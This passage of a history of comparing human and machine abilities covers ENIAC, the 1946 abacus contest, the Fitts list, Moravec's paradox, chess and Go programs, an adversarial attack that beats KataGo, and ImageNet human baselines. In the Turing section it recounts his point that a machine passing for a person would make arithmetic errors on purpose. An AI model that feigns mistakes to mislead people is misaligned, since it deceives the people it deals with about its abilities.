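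ENIAC also had little memory and was unreliable. It could hold only twenty ten-digit numbers. Multiplying required four of the twenty storage units and dividing required another four. The U.S. Army Ordnance Corps' *Electronic Computers Within the Ordnance Corps* (1961) says that at most sixteen units, and often fewer, were free for intermediate results. A person could record far more numbers on a sheet of paper. During ENIAC's first years at the Army's proving ground, its 19,000 vacuum tubes failed so often that it was out of action for long periods.

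The machine did better on energy, though, than early steam engines had. ENIAC, the first electronic computer, drew about 174 kilowatts, so a trajectory that took 30 seconds to calculate used about 1.5 kilowatt-hours. A resting human body uses about 100 watts, or 2 kilowatt-hours over the 20 hours of the desk calculation, so ENIAC used roughly as much energy as the person it replaced.

The university dedicated the machine in February 1946, too late for the war. In 1948 engineers modified it to run from stored instructions, which greatly shortened the preparation.

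### The Tokyo contest

In November 1946, when ENIAC was already running, an electric desk calculator lost a public contest to a Japanese abacus, a frame of beads on rods with one rod for each digit. The US Army newspaper *Stars and Stripes* sponsored the contest, which took place at a theater in Tokyo. Private Thomas Nathan Wood, who had won a competition to find the best calculator operator in Japan, competed against Kiyoshi Matsuzaki, a champion abacus operator from the postal savings bureau.

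*The Japanese Abacus* (Kojima, 1954) lists the time of each heat. The table shows the average for each event and the total number of correct answers.

| Event | Abacus, seconds | Calculator, seconds | Correct, abacus | Correct, calculator | Declared winner |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Adding 50 numbers of 3 to 6 digits | 75.4 | 116.6 | not listed | not listed | Abacus |
| 5 subtractions | 60.4 | 89.3 | 14 of 15 | 13 of 15 | Abacus |
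| 5 multiplications | 106.0 | 111.9 | 12 of 15 | 13 of 15 | Calculator |
| 5 divisions | 87.0 | 91.2 | 14 of 15 | 14 of 15 | Abacus |
| Mixed problems | 81.0 | 86.6 | all | not all | Abacus |

Matsuzaki won four of the five events with the abacus. He was also faster on average in multiplication, the event he lost, so he would have won all five if only speed had counted. In the three events with complete figures, the two men were equally accurate, with 40 correct answers out of 45 each.

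The calculator's only win is also doubtful. In the first multiplication heat, both men got four answers right and Matsuzaki finished 37 seconds sooner, but Kojima lists him as defeated, possibly because of a misprint. The judges made no decision in a subtraction heat with the same pattern.

The abacus did best at addition because setting a number on the beads also adds it to the total, while Wood had to key in each number before the machine could add it. In multiplication, he keyed in two numbers and the machine did all the intermediate work, which Matsuzaki had to do bead by bead. This work increases with the length of the numbers. The Abacus Committee of the Japan Chamber of Commerce and Industry, which was not a neutral judge, told Kojima that a first-grade operator beat the calculator at multiplication and division up to a total of about ten digits. It said the two were equal from ten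 to twelve digits and the calculator was better beyond that.

The result is weak evidence of how ordinary users would have done. A student who began in their teens and practiced an hour a day needed about two years to reach the first grade, and those who began later never reached it. Matsuzaki thought that even a third-grade operator could keep up with the calculator at addition and subtraction, but the licensing test makes this doubtful. It allowed five minutes for five columns of fifteen numbers, so a candidate who used all the time would need more than three minutes to add 50 numbers, while Wood needed less than two. Employers choosing office equipment also had to consider the price, and an abacus cost between 25 cents and $3.50.

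### Nordhaus's index of computing

Nordhaus used the speed of a person calculating by hand as the unit for comparing machines over a century and a half. On his scale, a person who adds two five-digit numbers in 7 seconds and multiplies two in 80 seconds has a computing power of one.

For much of the early period the index relies on the time a machine took to add. To include multiplication and memory, Nordhaus also used a formula by the roboticist Hans Moravec:

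power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length ÷ 2] ÷ [(7 × addition time + multiplication time) ÷ 8]

The numerator is an estimate of how much information each operation handles. The denominator is the average time per operation, assuming seven additions for each multiplication. For the person with a power of one, this average is (7 × 7 + 80) ÷ 8, or about 16 seconds. For later computers, Nordhaus used tests of more complicated tasks, such as compiling programs and simulating the weather. He linked the results to the earlier figures using machines that had scores on both.

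The typical machine of 1900 to 1939 had the power of about 18 people calculating by hand. The figure rose to 1,700 for the 1940s, 2.9 million for the 1960s, and about 840 billion for 2000 to 2006. Before the Second World War, computing improved by around 3 percent a year, probably no faster than the rest of the economy. The statistical break in this trend falls in about 1944, although neighboring years fit the data about as well.

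From 1850 to 2006, computing power rose by a factor of about 2 trillion, and the cost of a calculation, after inflation, fell by a factor of about 7 trillion. Autor reproduces a figure of 73 trillion, which is about ten times larger because it measures the cost against hourly wages, and those rose about tenfold.

Nordhaus tested whether linking so many measures had distorted the result. A colleague ran a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on an ordinary 1.7-gigahertz computer. The machine was 470 billion times as powerful as a person by Moravec's formula, close to the 410 billion in the index. The figures before 1945 are much less reliable, and some estimates for the same machine differ by a factor of three. Coyle and Hampton extended the series to 2022 in *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (2023) and found that the cost of computing kept falling quickly, though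 more slowly from the mid-2010s.

The index gives a person a score of one because it counts only arithmetic. By this measure, every commercial calculator of 1900 was superhuman, or at least faster than an ordinary clerk. Being able to drive, hold a conversation and recognize a friend did not raise a person's score. A comparison that included such abilities had to list them separately.

### The Fitts list

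The best-known early list came from air traffic control. In 1950 the Air Navigation Development Board, an American government body, paid for a study of what people should do in future control systems. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts, Henneman and eight other psychologists (1951) considered designs ranging from fully automatic control to human controllers with better displays. To help choose among them, they listed six abilities in which people seemed better than the machines of the day and five in which the machines seemed better.

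The first human advantage was detecting faint light and sound. The eye can see a match flare 15 miles away on a dark night, and the ear can almost hear air molecules colliding. The second was perceiving patterns. People recognize their own car from any angle, in any light and under any amount of dust, even though the image reaching the eye differs each time.

Third, people could improvise by continually thinking of new kinds of solution, while a machine could try only the kinds its designer had planned for. Fourth, people could store large amounts of information for years and recall the relevant part when they needed it. Fifth, people could reason inductively, which means drawing a general principle from many observations. The example given was the original idea behind Einstein's theory. Sixth, people could use judgment. An experienced controller could handle a new kind of emergency by drawing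 on similar past ones.

Machines responded faster than people and applied force more smoothly. In one experiment, researchers blindfolded and disoriented pilots in the air, then showed them their instruments and asked them to level the plane. The pilots took 1.55 seconds on average to begin moving the controls. Machines also did repetitive work with fewer errors and without getting bored.

Third, machines were better at storing information briefly and then erasing it completely. An air traffic controller handling one aircraft after another has to forget the last one's altitude, which people find hard. Fourth, machines were better at deduction, including calculation. Fifth, they could do many things at once, while a person doing demanding mental work was "essentially a one-channel computer".

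Fitts and colleagues called some of their statements little better than informed opinion and warned that nobody could foresee what future machines would do. They also expected the best division of work between people and machines to depend on the budget. Most items on their list lack a unit, a reference human and test conditions, so it is hard to say when a machine has passed people on them. In principle, we could date when machines passed people at detecting a match from 15 miles away, but we can't do the same for exercising judgment until somebody specifies a test.

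The study's most original advice, which is not on the list, was to have machines monitor people. For example, a machine could prevent a controller from assigning two aircraft to the same block of space. Engineers commonly expected the reverse, with automatic equipment running the system while a person watched it and took over in an emergency. Fitts and colleagues thought this was one of the worst jobs to give a person, because people with little to do become inattentive and sometimes fall asleep, and nobody can take over sensibly without knowing what has just happened.

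### Jordan's objection

In 1963 the psychologist Nehemiah Jordan accepted the facts in every version of the Fitts list but objected to comparing people with machines. He argued that a comparison has to describe both in the same terms, and these are usually the engineer's terms, such as speed, force and error rate. Once engineers can describe a task that way, they can in principle build a machine that does it better, so every comparison gives them a reason to remove the person. Jordan concluded that people and machines are complementary. People are flexible but inconsistent, while machines are consistent but inflexible, so a designer should ask how the two can work together.

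Fitts himself recognized much of this problem. In 1962 he wrote that if psychologists understood how a person performed a function, engineers should be able to build a device that performed it as well or better. Any remaining human advantage would then show only that psychologists did not yet understand how people performed that function. He called his own attempt at a list "trivial and somewhat misleading".

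Later critics added that automating a task changes the abilities of the people who remain. In an example from the 1951 study, a pilot who routinely uses automatic landing equipment may lose the skill of landing by hand. If a designer automates landing because the machine is slightly better, the pilot's skill may decline until the machine is much better.

De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, defended the list as a scientific theory. They took its central rule to be a prediction that organizations automate a task when a machine does it better. They judged the list by six standards: plausible assumptions, consistency with existing knowledge, clear meaning, simplicity, agreement with observation, and success in new cases. They argued that it met all six because machines in aviation, robotics and driving had taken over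 the routine work and left diagnosis and planning to people. They objected that theories of complementarity gave no definite answer about what to automate, so no observation could show them to be wrong.

De Winter and Dodou also answered the claim that comparison always removes the person. They argued that the list does not treat people as inferior machines, because it includes abilities, such as inductive reasoning, that nobody can describe in mechanical terms. This is the weakest part of their defense, because they also noted that machine learning had brought inductive reasoning to computers.

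Machine learning also weakens Jordan's argument. He assumed that a comparison needs a description of how the task is done, but a researcher can give a person and an AI system the same photographs and count the correct labels without knowing how either recognizes anything. Researchers can therefore compare results without assuming that people work like machines. Jordan's advice on design holds up better than his objection to comparison. Even a designer who wants people and machines to complement each other has to know what each does well, and measure again after the work changes.

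### Licklider's partnership

J. C. R. Licklider, an American psychologist who later funded much of the early research on interactive computing, drew up a comparison for this purpose in "Man-Computer Symbiosis" (1960). He described people as "noisy, narrow-band devices" with many channels active at once. Computers were fast and accurate but could do only one or a few elementary operations at a time. People could change their plans when they received new information, while computers had to follow their original program.

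Fitts and colleagues gave machines the advantage in doing many things at once, while Licklider gave it to people, because they counted different things. Fitts and colleagues counted tasks that need attention, such as following several aircraft, which people manage badly. Licklider counted signals passing through the nervous system, where an enormous number of cells work simultaneously. "Parallel processing" is therefore two dimensions, and in 1960 machines led in handling several tasks at once, while people led in processing many signals at once.

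In 1957 Licklider recorded how he spent his time, to find out which parts of his work a computer could take over. About 85 percent of what he considered thinking time went on preparation, such as finding information, calculating and plotting graphs. In one case he spent hours putting data from several experiments into comparable form, and then needed only seconds to see the answer. He was the only subject and admitted that the sample was inadequate. Still, the figures suggested that a machine could save most of a scientist's time even if it could not do the part that required insight.

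In the partnership he proposed, people would set the goals, form the hypotheses and judge the results, and computers would do the routine work. He did not expect this arrangement to last forever. He cited an Air Force estimate that machines might solve significant military problems on their own by 1980, which left perhaps 15 years for the partnership once engineers had developed it, though he added that it could be 10 years or 500.

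### Turing on what machines will never do

The Fitts list described "present-day machines", but many people have made the stronger claim that a machine will never do some particular thing. The British mathematician Alan Turing answered such claims in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), which proposed testing whether a machine could pass for a person in a typed conversation. He listed things that machines supposedly could never do, including being kind, having a sense of humor, making mistakes, learning from experience, enjoying strawberries and cream, and doing something really new.

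Turing pointed out that people seldom supported these claims. He thought they were generalizing from the machines they had seen, which were ugly, built for one narrow purpose and useless for anything slightly different. Those machines were a poor guide because many of their limitations came from small memories, and memories were growing. The complaint that machines lacked variety was largely about storage, since a machine with little storage can't behave in many different ways.

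Turing wrote that a machine might be made to enjoy strawberries and cream, but that trying to do so would be idiotic. He also distinguished mistakes caused by a fault in the mechanism from wrong conclusions. A machine that works perfectly can still reach a false conclusion if it generalizes from limited evidence, as people do. A machine trying to pass for a person would have to make arithmetic errors on purpose, since perfect answers would reveal that it was a machine. In Turing's sample conversation, the witness takes about 30 seconds to add 34,957 and 70,764 and gets the answer wrong by 100.

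This reply removes a bad reason for thinking that machines will never do something, but it does not show that they will. Each item still has to be checked against existing machines. The table does this for the Fitts list as of the end of 2026.

| Ability | Ahead in 1951 | Does the advantage still hold in 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting faint light or sound | People | No. Instruments register single photons and sounds too faint to hear. |
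| Perceiving patterns | People | Partly. Machines match or beat people on many recognition tests, but not in every setting. |
| Improvising | People | Partly. AI systems improvise in software, but people still lead in much physical work. |
| Long-term storage and relevant recall | People | Mostly not. Machines store far more, though AI systems sometimes invent facts. |
| Inductive reasoning | People | Partly. Machine learning is a form of induction, but people often need fewer examples. |
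| Judgment | People | Unsettled. There is no agreed unit. |
| Fast response and smooth force | Machines | Yes. |
| Repetitive, routine work | Machines | Yes, where objects and surroundings are uniform. |
| Brief storage and complete erasure | Machines | Yes for working memory. What an AI model learned in training is hard to remove. |
| Deduction and calculation | Machines | Yes. |
| Doing many things at once | Machines | Yes for separate tasks, which is what Fitts and colleagues meant. |

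Since 1951, machines have caught up with or passed people in abilities on the human side of the list, and people have not regained the lead in any on the machine side.

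## Chess, Go, sight and movement, 1950s to 2020s

In 1997 a computer beat the world chess champion, but no robot could reliably clear an unfamiliar dinner table. Hans Moravec, the roboticist whose formula Nordhaus used to rate computers, had described this pattern in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers match adults at checkers or intelligence tests, but difficult or impossible to give them the sight and mobility of a one-year-old. Writers on AI call this Moravec's paradox.

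Moravec's explanation was evolutionary. Animals that saw or moved badly tended to die young, so hundreds of millions of years of selection improved both abilities, and people now use them without noticing any effort. Arithmetic is too recent for selection to have improved it in the same way. He estimated that a person working through a calculation carries out less than one simple instruction a second, while a computer would need to carry out a billion a second to match a single retina. A machine therefore needs far more computing power to match people at seeing than to beat them at arithmetic.

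Moravec's paradox is a loose generalization. Moravec did not test it on a list of tasks chosen in advance, and tasks that are easy or hard for both people and machines attract less attention than the surprising ones.

### From the retina to the brain

The figure for the retina comes from Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998). He chose the retina because biologists understood it well and robot vision programs did a similar job. About a million nerve fibers leave it, each signaling edges or movement in one small patch of the image, and it handles about ten images a second. A vision program needed about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. Matching the retina therefore takes

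1,000,000 detections × 100 instructions × 10 images a second = 1 billion instructions a second,

or 1,000 MIPS (million instructions per second). Moravec took the whole brain to be about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gave him 100 million MIPS.

The largest supercomputers of 1998 could do a few million MIPS, but he doubted that anyone would use a $20 million machine to imitate one person. He thought humanlike machines would make economic sense when their hardware cost about $1,000. Computing power had doubled every two years after the war and seemed by then to be doubling every year, so he expected cheap enough hardware in the 2020s. This part of the forecast has held up well. In 2022 a graphics card for home computers that cost about $1,600 could do some 80 trillion arithmetic operations a second, close to the 100 trillion instructions in his estimate, although the two units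 differ slightly.

The estimate itself is shakier. Moravec gave the retina an area of less than one square centimeter, but the human retina covers about eleven. If it is half a millimeter thick, as he assumed, the brain is only about 3,000 times as large, and the estimate falls to about 3 million MIPS. Anders Sandberg's *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998) compared numbers of neurons instead of volumes. By his count the brain has 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as the retina, which gives 1 to 10 million MIPS. Sandberg thought this meant Moravec's figure was too low, but it means the figure was too high. He also counted the signals passing between groups of cells in the cortex, which gave 10 billion MIPS.

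Sandberg's lowest and highest figures differ by a factor of 10,000, but a machine that doubles in power every year would make up that difference in about 13 years.

### The rising water

Moravec compared human abilities to a landscape that computers are slowly flooding. Arithmetic and rote memory are the lowlands, chess and theorem proving are the foothills, and walking, hand-eye coordination and dealing with other people are the peaks. Abilities that take more computing power to match are higher up, so many of the things people find easiest are at the top. The water began to cover the lowlands around 1950, when computers replaced human calculators and record clerks. By 1998 it had reached the foothills, and Moravec expected it to cover the peaks within another half century.

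He thought the speed of progress in AI depended on computing power. In *Power and Presence* (1998), he argued that research budgets had shrunk about as fast as computers became cheaper. Researchers used $10 million machines in the mid-1960s and $10,000 workstations in the late 1980s, and both ran at about 1 MIPS. When the available power began to rise after 1990, programs started to recognize speech and steer vehicles across the country.

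His best evidence is from vision. Some programs could already find objects in a cluttered bin, but they needed about an hour at 10 MIPS. At 10,000 MIPS, the same work takes less than four seconds, which is fast enough for a useful robot and not just a laboratory demonstration.

The economist Robin Hanson objected that Moravec's examples, such as chess and speech recognition, came from fields that researchers already knew to be short of computing power. Many other researchers had chosen problems where they thought they lacked knowledge, which faster hardware would not supply. Hanson also asked whether Moravec would fire most AI researchers and buy supercomputers for the rest. In Moravec's example, 1,000 researchers would have enough computing power for human-level AI after 20 years, and ten researchers with the same total budget would have it after 14. But he thought ten people could not do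 enough trial and error in that time. In saying so, he conceded much of Hanson's point, because researchers find out what the program should do by trial and error.

Another commentator, Dan Clemmensen, estimated that $6,000 worth of reprogrammable chips would let a desktop computer match the best chess machine's power on other kinds of problem. He concluded that the hardware for human-level AI already existed in 1998 and that the rest was "merely" programming, though if he was right about the hardware, the programming took decades.

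The landscape also ranks all abilities by height against a single water level. Moravec placed both social interaction and hand-eye coordination among the peaks, but by 2026 AI systems were much better at conversation than at handling unfamiliar objects.

### How chess programs won

Chess has simple rules but about 10¹²⁰ possible games, by a common estimate. In 1950 the American mathematician Claude Shannon described how a computer might play it anyway, and most chess programs of the next six decades followed his plan.

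The program lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own answers to those, and so on to a chosen depth. It then scores the position at the end of each sequence. A simple scoring rule counts a pawn as 1, a bishop as 3 and a queen as 9, with adjustments for factors such as king safety. Finally, the program works backward through the tree of moves, assuming that it will choose the highest score on its own turn and the opponent will choose the lowest.

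A typical chess position has about 35 legal moves, so looking ahead 14 half-moves (seven by each side) means examining 35¹⁴, or about 4 × 10²¹, positions. Pruning makes this manageable. If the program has found a move that keeps the game level, and then finds that another move lets the opponent capture its queen for nothing, it can reject the second move without examining the opponent's other replies. If the program always examined the best move first, pruning would cut the number of positions to roughly its square root, here 35⁷, or about 64 billion.

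Deep Blue, the IBM computer that played Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined about 200 million positions a second. At that speed 64 billion positions take a little over five minutes, and tournament rules allow about three minutes a move on average. This fits the average depth of 14 half-moves that Moravec gives. Deep Blue also had a library of openings and endings, and a scoring rule that its builders tuned with the help of grandmasters. It combined 30 ordinary processors with 480 chips designed only for chess (Hsu, 1999, *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*).

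Chess programs passed weaker human players long before they beat the world champion. The first complete chess program, in 1957, played about as well as a beginner. MIT's Mac Hack had reached the average level of American tournament players by the end of 1968, around when the AI pioneer Herbert Simon had forecast that a computer would be world champion. A program earned a master's rating in 1981, and another beat a grandmaster in a tournament in 1988. The world champion, Garry Kasparov, won his first match against Deep Blue 4–2 in 1996 and lost the second 3½–2½ a year later.

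Six games are weak evidence that Deep Blue was the better player. Kasparov had not seen its recent games, while IBM's team could study hundreds of his and adjust the program between games. IBM then refused a rematch. Champions drew three matches against commercial programs in 2002 and 2003. The last known win by a person against a top program under normal tournament conditions was in November 2005. A year later, the world champion Vladimir Kramnik lost 4–2 to a program running on an ordinary computer.

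Moravec used Deep Blue to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions to examine a chess position, so Deep Blue was equivalent to an ordinary computer running at about 3 million MIPS, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But nobody had measured that fraction, and Hsu's figure of up to 40,000 instructions per position could raise the required fraction to about a twelfth.

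A mobile phone later undermined the check. In 2009 the program Pocket Fritz 4, running on a phone, won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw. It played at about the level of the world champion, though ten games give only a rough measure of strength. It examined fewer than 20,000 positions a second, a ten-thousandth of Deep Blue's search speed, and better programming made up the difference. By Moravec's accounting, that speed is equivalent to 320 MIPS, or about a 300,000th of a brain.

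### What learning added in Go

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid of lines, trying to surround territory and capture each other's stones. There are usually a few hundred legal moves, so the tree of possibilities grows much faster than in chess. Scoring a position is even harder, because counting stones reveals little about who is ahead and a group's survival may depend on a fight dozens of moves away.

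*Learning to Play* (2026) divides Go programs into three generations. The first, which included GNU Go, used hand-written rules and reached the level of a middling amateur. The second, which included MoGo and Crazy Stone, reached strong amateur level with a method called Monte Carlo tree search. These programs score a position by playing many partly random games from it to the end, rather than by rules, and they spend more time on the moves that have won most often so far.

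DeepMind's AlphaGo added neural networks, which are programs that adjust millions of internal numbers to fit examples. One network picked out promising moves, so the search could ignore most of the others, and another estimated the chance of winning from a position. The networks learned first from games between strong human players and then from games AlphaGo played against itself. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, 4–1 in 2016, and the top-ranked player, Ke Jie, in 2017. Later that year DeepMind announced a version that had learned only from playing itself. It won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten Ke Jie.

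The later open-source program KataGo learns in a similar way. It plays itself, using search to choose each move. It then trains one part of its network to predict the move the search will choose, and another part to predict who will win. The improved network makes the next round of searches stronger. After enough rounds, the network has learned much of what earlier programs had to find by searching. In 2022, KataGo without any search played about as well as one of Europe's hundred best players.

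Programs thus learned to judge positions in ways that nobody had managed to write down as rules. Learning also produced moves that no teacher would have suggested. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) cites Move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee, a move that went against centuries of accepted wisdom and led experts to rethink parts of the game.

### Sight and movement

Learning improved machine vision even more. In one 2011 experiment, people and a program learned to sort abstract shapes into two groups from the same number of examples. According to *AI Performance on Human Tasks*, people got 13.7 percent wrong and the program got 50 percent wrong, which is no better than guessing. The program measured small patches of each image and had no way to represent symmetry or alignment.

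The best-known test was the ImageNet contest, in which a program had five guesses at which of 1,000 categories a photograph belonged to. The lowest error rate was 28.2 percent in 2010. In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet brought it down to 15.3 percent, and by 2015 another had reached 4.5 percent, slightly below the 5.1 percent of a person who had practiced on the categories. The networks still made errors that few people would make, such as mistaking a statue for a man.

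Progress in movement has been slower. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* rates machines below people in dexterity except at specific tasks, which was still broadly true at the end of 2026. This is probably partly because robots have fewer examples to learn from. A Go program can play millions of games against itself, and the internet is full of photographs, but a robot learning to fold shirts has to practice on real shirts in real time, or in a simulation that models cloth slightly inaccurately.

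### How long it took to cross the human range

AI Impacts, a research group that studies the pace of AI, measured how long machines took to go from beginner level to the best human level at several tasks. For each task, its researchers chose a measure and set a lower and an upper level of human performance. They then looked for the year a machine first reached each level and calculated the number of years between them.

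*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (AI Impacts, 2020) measures skill in Elo ratings. A player rated 400 above an opponent should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. A beginner is rated around 800, and the highest human rating was 2882. A graph by Moravec, who gave no source for it, puts a program at about 800 in 1957. The program Rybka reached 2902 in 2006, so programs took 49 years to go from beginner level to above the highest human rating. Using Deep Blue's 1997 match win over Kasparov as the endpoint would make it 40 years.

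*Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020) estimates that machines reached beginner level before 1987, based on informed guesses from a Go programmer and a Go website. For *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), AI Impacts had five people try the test and took their median score, 81 percent, as the untrained level. The table also draws on two other AI Impacts reports from 2020, *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (checkers) and *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (a video game of war and resource management), and takes a figure for limit poker from *AI Performance on Human Tasks*.

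| Task | From | To | Dates | Years |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Draughts | Beginner | Best human | About 1956 to 1994 | 38 |
| Chess | Beginner | Highest human rating | 1957 to 2006 | 49 |
| Go | Beginner | Top-ranked player | Before 1987 to 2017 | Over 30 |
| Diabetic retinopathy | Just below expert | Expert | 1996 to 2016 | 20 (given as about 10) |
| Limit poker | Better than average | Unbeatable | 1997 to 2015 | 18 |
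| StarCraft | Beginner | High professional | 1998 to 2019 | 21 |
| ImageNet | Untrained adult | One trained person | 2012 to 2015 | 3 |

Diabetic retinopathy is eye damage that doctors diagnose from photographs of the back of the eye. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* says that machines took about ten years to reach expert level, but the dates on the same page are twenty years apart. Machines also did not cross the whole human range in that time, because the 1996 program was already better than specialists at finding diseased eyes. It found 88.4 percent of them, compared with the specialists' average of 82 percent, but correctly cleared only 83.5 percent of healthy eyes, compared with their 95 percent.

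In the table, crossings that began later took less time. The two that began in the 1950s took 38 and 49 years, the three from the late 1990s took about 20, and the one from 2012 took three. Much of this pattern could come from the choice of tasks, because the table contains only finished crossings. A researcher writing in 2020 could not have listed a crossing that began in 2012 and took longer than eight years, or one that began in 1998 and took longer than 22. StarCraft's 21 years is almost the longest possible. Dexterity, which researchers have worked on since the 1960s, is not in the table, and adding it as an unfinished crossing of more than half a century would break the trend.

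The table also leaves out several early successes. Schaeffer (2001), in *A Gamut of Games*, reported that programs were already better than the best people at Othello and Scrabble. Modern Othello dates only from 1971, so machines crossed the entire range of human skill at it in less than 30 years, well before they had done so in Go.

The length of a crossing also depends on how wide a range of human ability it covers. The chess figure covers everyone from a novice to the strongest player in history. The ImageNet range is narrower, because even the "untrained" people had spent their whole lives recognizing objects, and the "trained" level was the score of one person who had practiced on a few hundred pictures. The length also depends on which milestone marks the end. In poker, a program beat a team of professionals about ten years after the 1997 starting point, but the figure in the table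 runs to 2015, when researchers produced a program that nobody could beat in the long run.

Chess ratings allow a cleaner test because the task stayed the same. Programs gained about 2,100 points in the 49 years to 2006, or 43 a year, and then about 47 a year until 2020, when the best was rated 3558. They seem to have improved at much the same pace before and after they passed people, although engine and human ratings come from separate lists, so the levels are only roughly comparable.

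This is weak evidence for faster crossings. Learning probably shortened some of them, since hand-written rules had failed for decades at recognizing photographs and learning succeeded within a few years. To show that crossings in general are speeding up, researchers would have to choose the tasks before knowing the results and include the ones that machines fail to finish.

The date when a machine first beats people can also depend on the conditions of the contest. In December 2018 DeepMind's AlphaStar defeated two professional StarCraft II players. Korzekwa (2019), in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, largely agrees with critics who said that AlphaStar won because it could control its units faster and more accurately than any person. On that view, AlphaStar had beaten professionals at the game as a whole but had not yet surpassed them at strategy.

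### How to beat a superhuman Go program

Grace dated superhuman Go to 2017 by reasoning from win rates. If the May version of AlphaGo could beat Ke Jie in more than 11 percent of games, then the later version, which beat the May version in 89 percent, should beat him more than half the time. This assumes that results against one opponent predict results against another, which is not always true in Go.

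Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo. It used a copy of KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, and it learned only from games against KataGo. It won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against a version of KataGo much stronger than any person, yet it played Go badly and lost to human amateurs.

The trick was to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then to surround the ring. KataGo typically put its chance of winning above 99 percent for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before losing the whole group. Searching more positions helped only a little. When KataGo examined ten million positions a move, which can take more than an hour, it lost 36 of 50 games.

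One member of the team, a Go expert, studied the games and then, with no computer help, won more than 90 percent of his online games against a top-ranked KataGo program. He won even after giving it nine free stones at the start. A professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Other people have since used the method against several leading programs. Nobody seems to have found it during KataGo's first three years, although many professionals trained with the program.

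KataGo's developer responded by adding positions with such rings to its training. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defense and two others. A newly trained attacker beat the May 2024 version of KataGo in 56 percent of games, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions a move. For the second defense, they put another version through nine rounds of attack and defense. It learned to beat every earlier attacker. But a new attacker, trained with less than 5 percent of the computing used to train the defender, won 81 percent of games when the defender searched 512 positions a move. The third defense, a program with a different type of neural network, had the same weakness.

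People can learn to avoid the trap from a short explanation. KataGo's results against people who play normally are superhuman, but it is worse than a careful amateur at recognizing that a ring of stones is about to be captured.

### People and engines together

For some years a person with a chess program could beat a program playing alone. In 1998 Kasparov organized the first match in which each player had a computer. In 2005 a website held a "freestyle" tournament that allowed any combination of people and machines. Kasparov wrote in a 2010 essay that strong players with ordinary laptops beat Hydra, a specialized chess supercomputer. Two American amateurs running three computers at once won the tournament. They were good at deciding which positions each program should examine and when to distrust it.

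The crossing date for such teams, when the person stops improving the result, probably came during the 2010s, though nobody has measured it well. By 2021 the best engines were rated about 700 points above the world champion, Magnus Carlsen, so he could expect to score about two points in 100 games against them. A player that much weaker than the engine will usually make the result worse by overruling it. In correspondence chess, where players may use engines and take days over a move, nearly all games between top players now end in draws.

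Chess players also began to learn from engines. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) compared 11.6 million moves from tournament games between 1985 and 2021 with the choices of Stockfish, one of the strongest engines. About half the moves were by each year's top 20 players, top 20 juniors and top 20 players over 65, and the rest were by their opponents. The study left out the first ten moves of each game and everything after the sixtieth.

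The best players' moves gradually became more accurate over the period. Their accuracy had a correlation of 0.75 with the rating of the best available engine, but two things that both improve over 36 years will correlate even if neither causes the other. Only the juniors improved abruptly, around 1999, when powerful home computers and the internet were spreading. Bilalić and colleagues think access to both is the likely cause. The age record for becoming a grandmaster fits this explanation. Bobby Fischer set it at 15 years and 6 months in 1958, and it stood until 1991, but by 2002 it had fallen to 12 years and 7 months.

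The neural-network engines of the late 2010s have had no clear effect so far on the accuracy of elite players. Carlsen called one of them, DeepMind's AlphaZero, his "hero" and began sacrificing pieces more often for long-term advantages, yet his most accurate years were around 2012 and 2013. The accuracy measure may miss part of the benefit, since a surprising move can confuse a human opponent and win the game even if Stockfish rates another move slightly higher.

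Go players gained more than chess players from the same technology. Bilalić and colleagues cite research in which the quality of professionals' moves barely changed until a free neural program appeared in 2017, then rose by about two percentage points in less than two years. Korean players doing military service, who had no access to such programs, did not improve significantly. Chess players had already trained with superhuman engines for a decade by then, so they probably had less left to learn.

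## Claims of human parity on tests, and which humans were meant, since 2015

A chess program that beats the world champion has passed a known person with a known rating. Labeling photographs, transcribing telephone calls and answering questions about a paragraph have no champion, so when researchers began to report human-level results on such tests, they had to produce the human score themselves, often from a few people in a hurry.

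### One annotator and a thousand categories

The human error rate on ImageNet, 5.1 percent, comes from one person. According to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organizers built a web page that showed a photograph next to a list of the 1,000 categories, each with 13 example pictures. The annotator picked five categories for each photograph. Untrained people found this extremely hard, mainly because they didn't know which categories existed, so the organizers relied on two people who practiced first. One practiced on 500 images, then labeled 1,500 and got 5.1 percent wrong. The other practiced on 100, then labeled 258 and got 12.0 percent wrong. GoogLeNet, the winning program of 2014, did worse than the first annotator, getting 6.8 percent of the same 1,500 images wrong.

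A few months later, a Microsoft team reported an error rate of 4.94 percent in *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) and described it as the first published result to surpass people on this contest. The margin is equivalent to two or three photographs in 1,500. In a sample that small, the annotator's true error rate could easily have been a percentage point higher or lower. The team warned that its result did not show that machines were better than people at recognizing objects in general. If the organizers had used only the less practiced annotator, the crossing date would have been 2013, when the winning program's error rate was 11.7 percent.

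The human score also depended on the choice of categories, which included more than 120 breeds of dog. About 37 percent of the better annotator's errors came from confusing similar things, such as breeds, and another 24 percent came from overlooking a category. With fewer dog breeds, the human score would have been harder for a machine to beat. GoogLeNet had more trouble with small or thin objects and with photographs altered with a filter.

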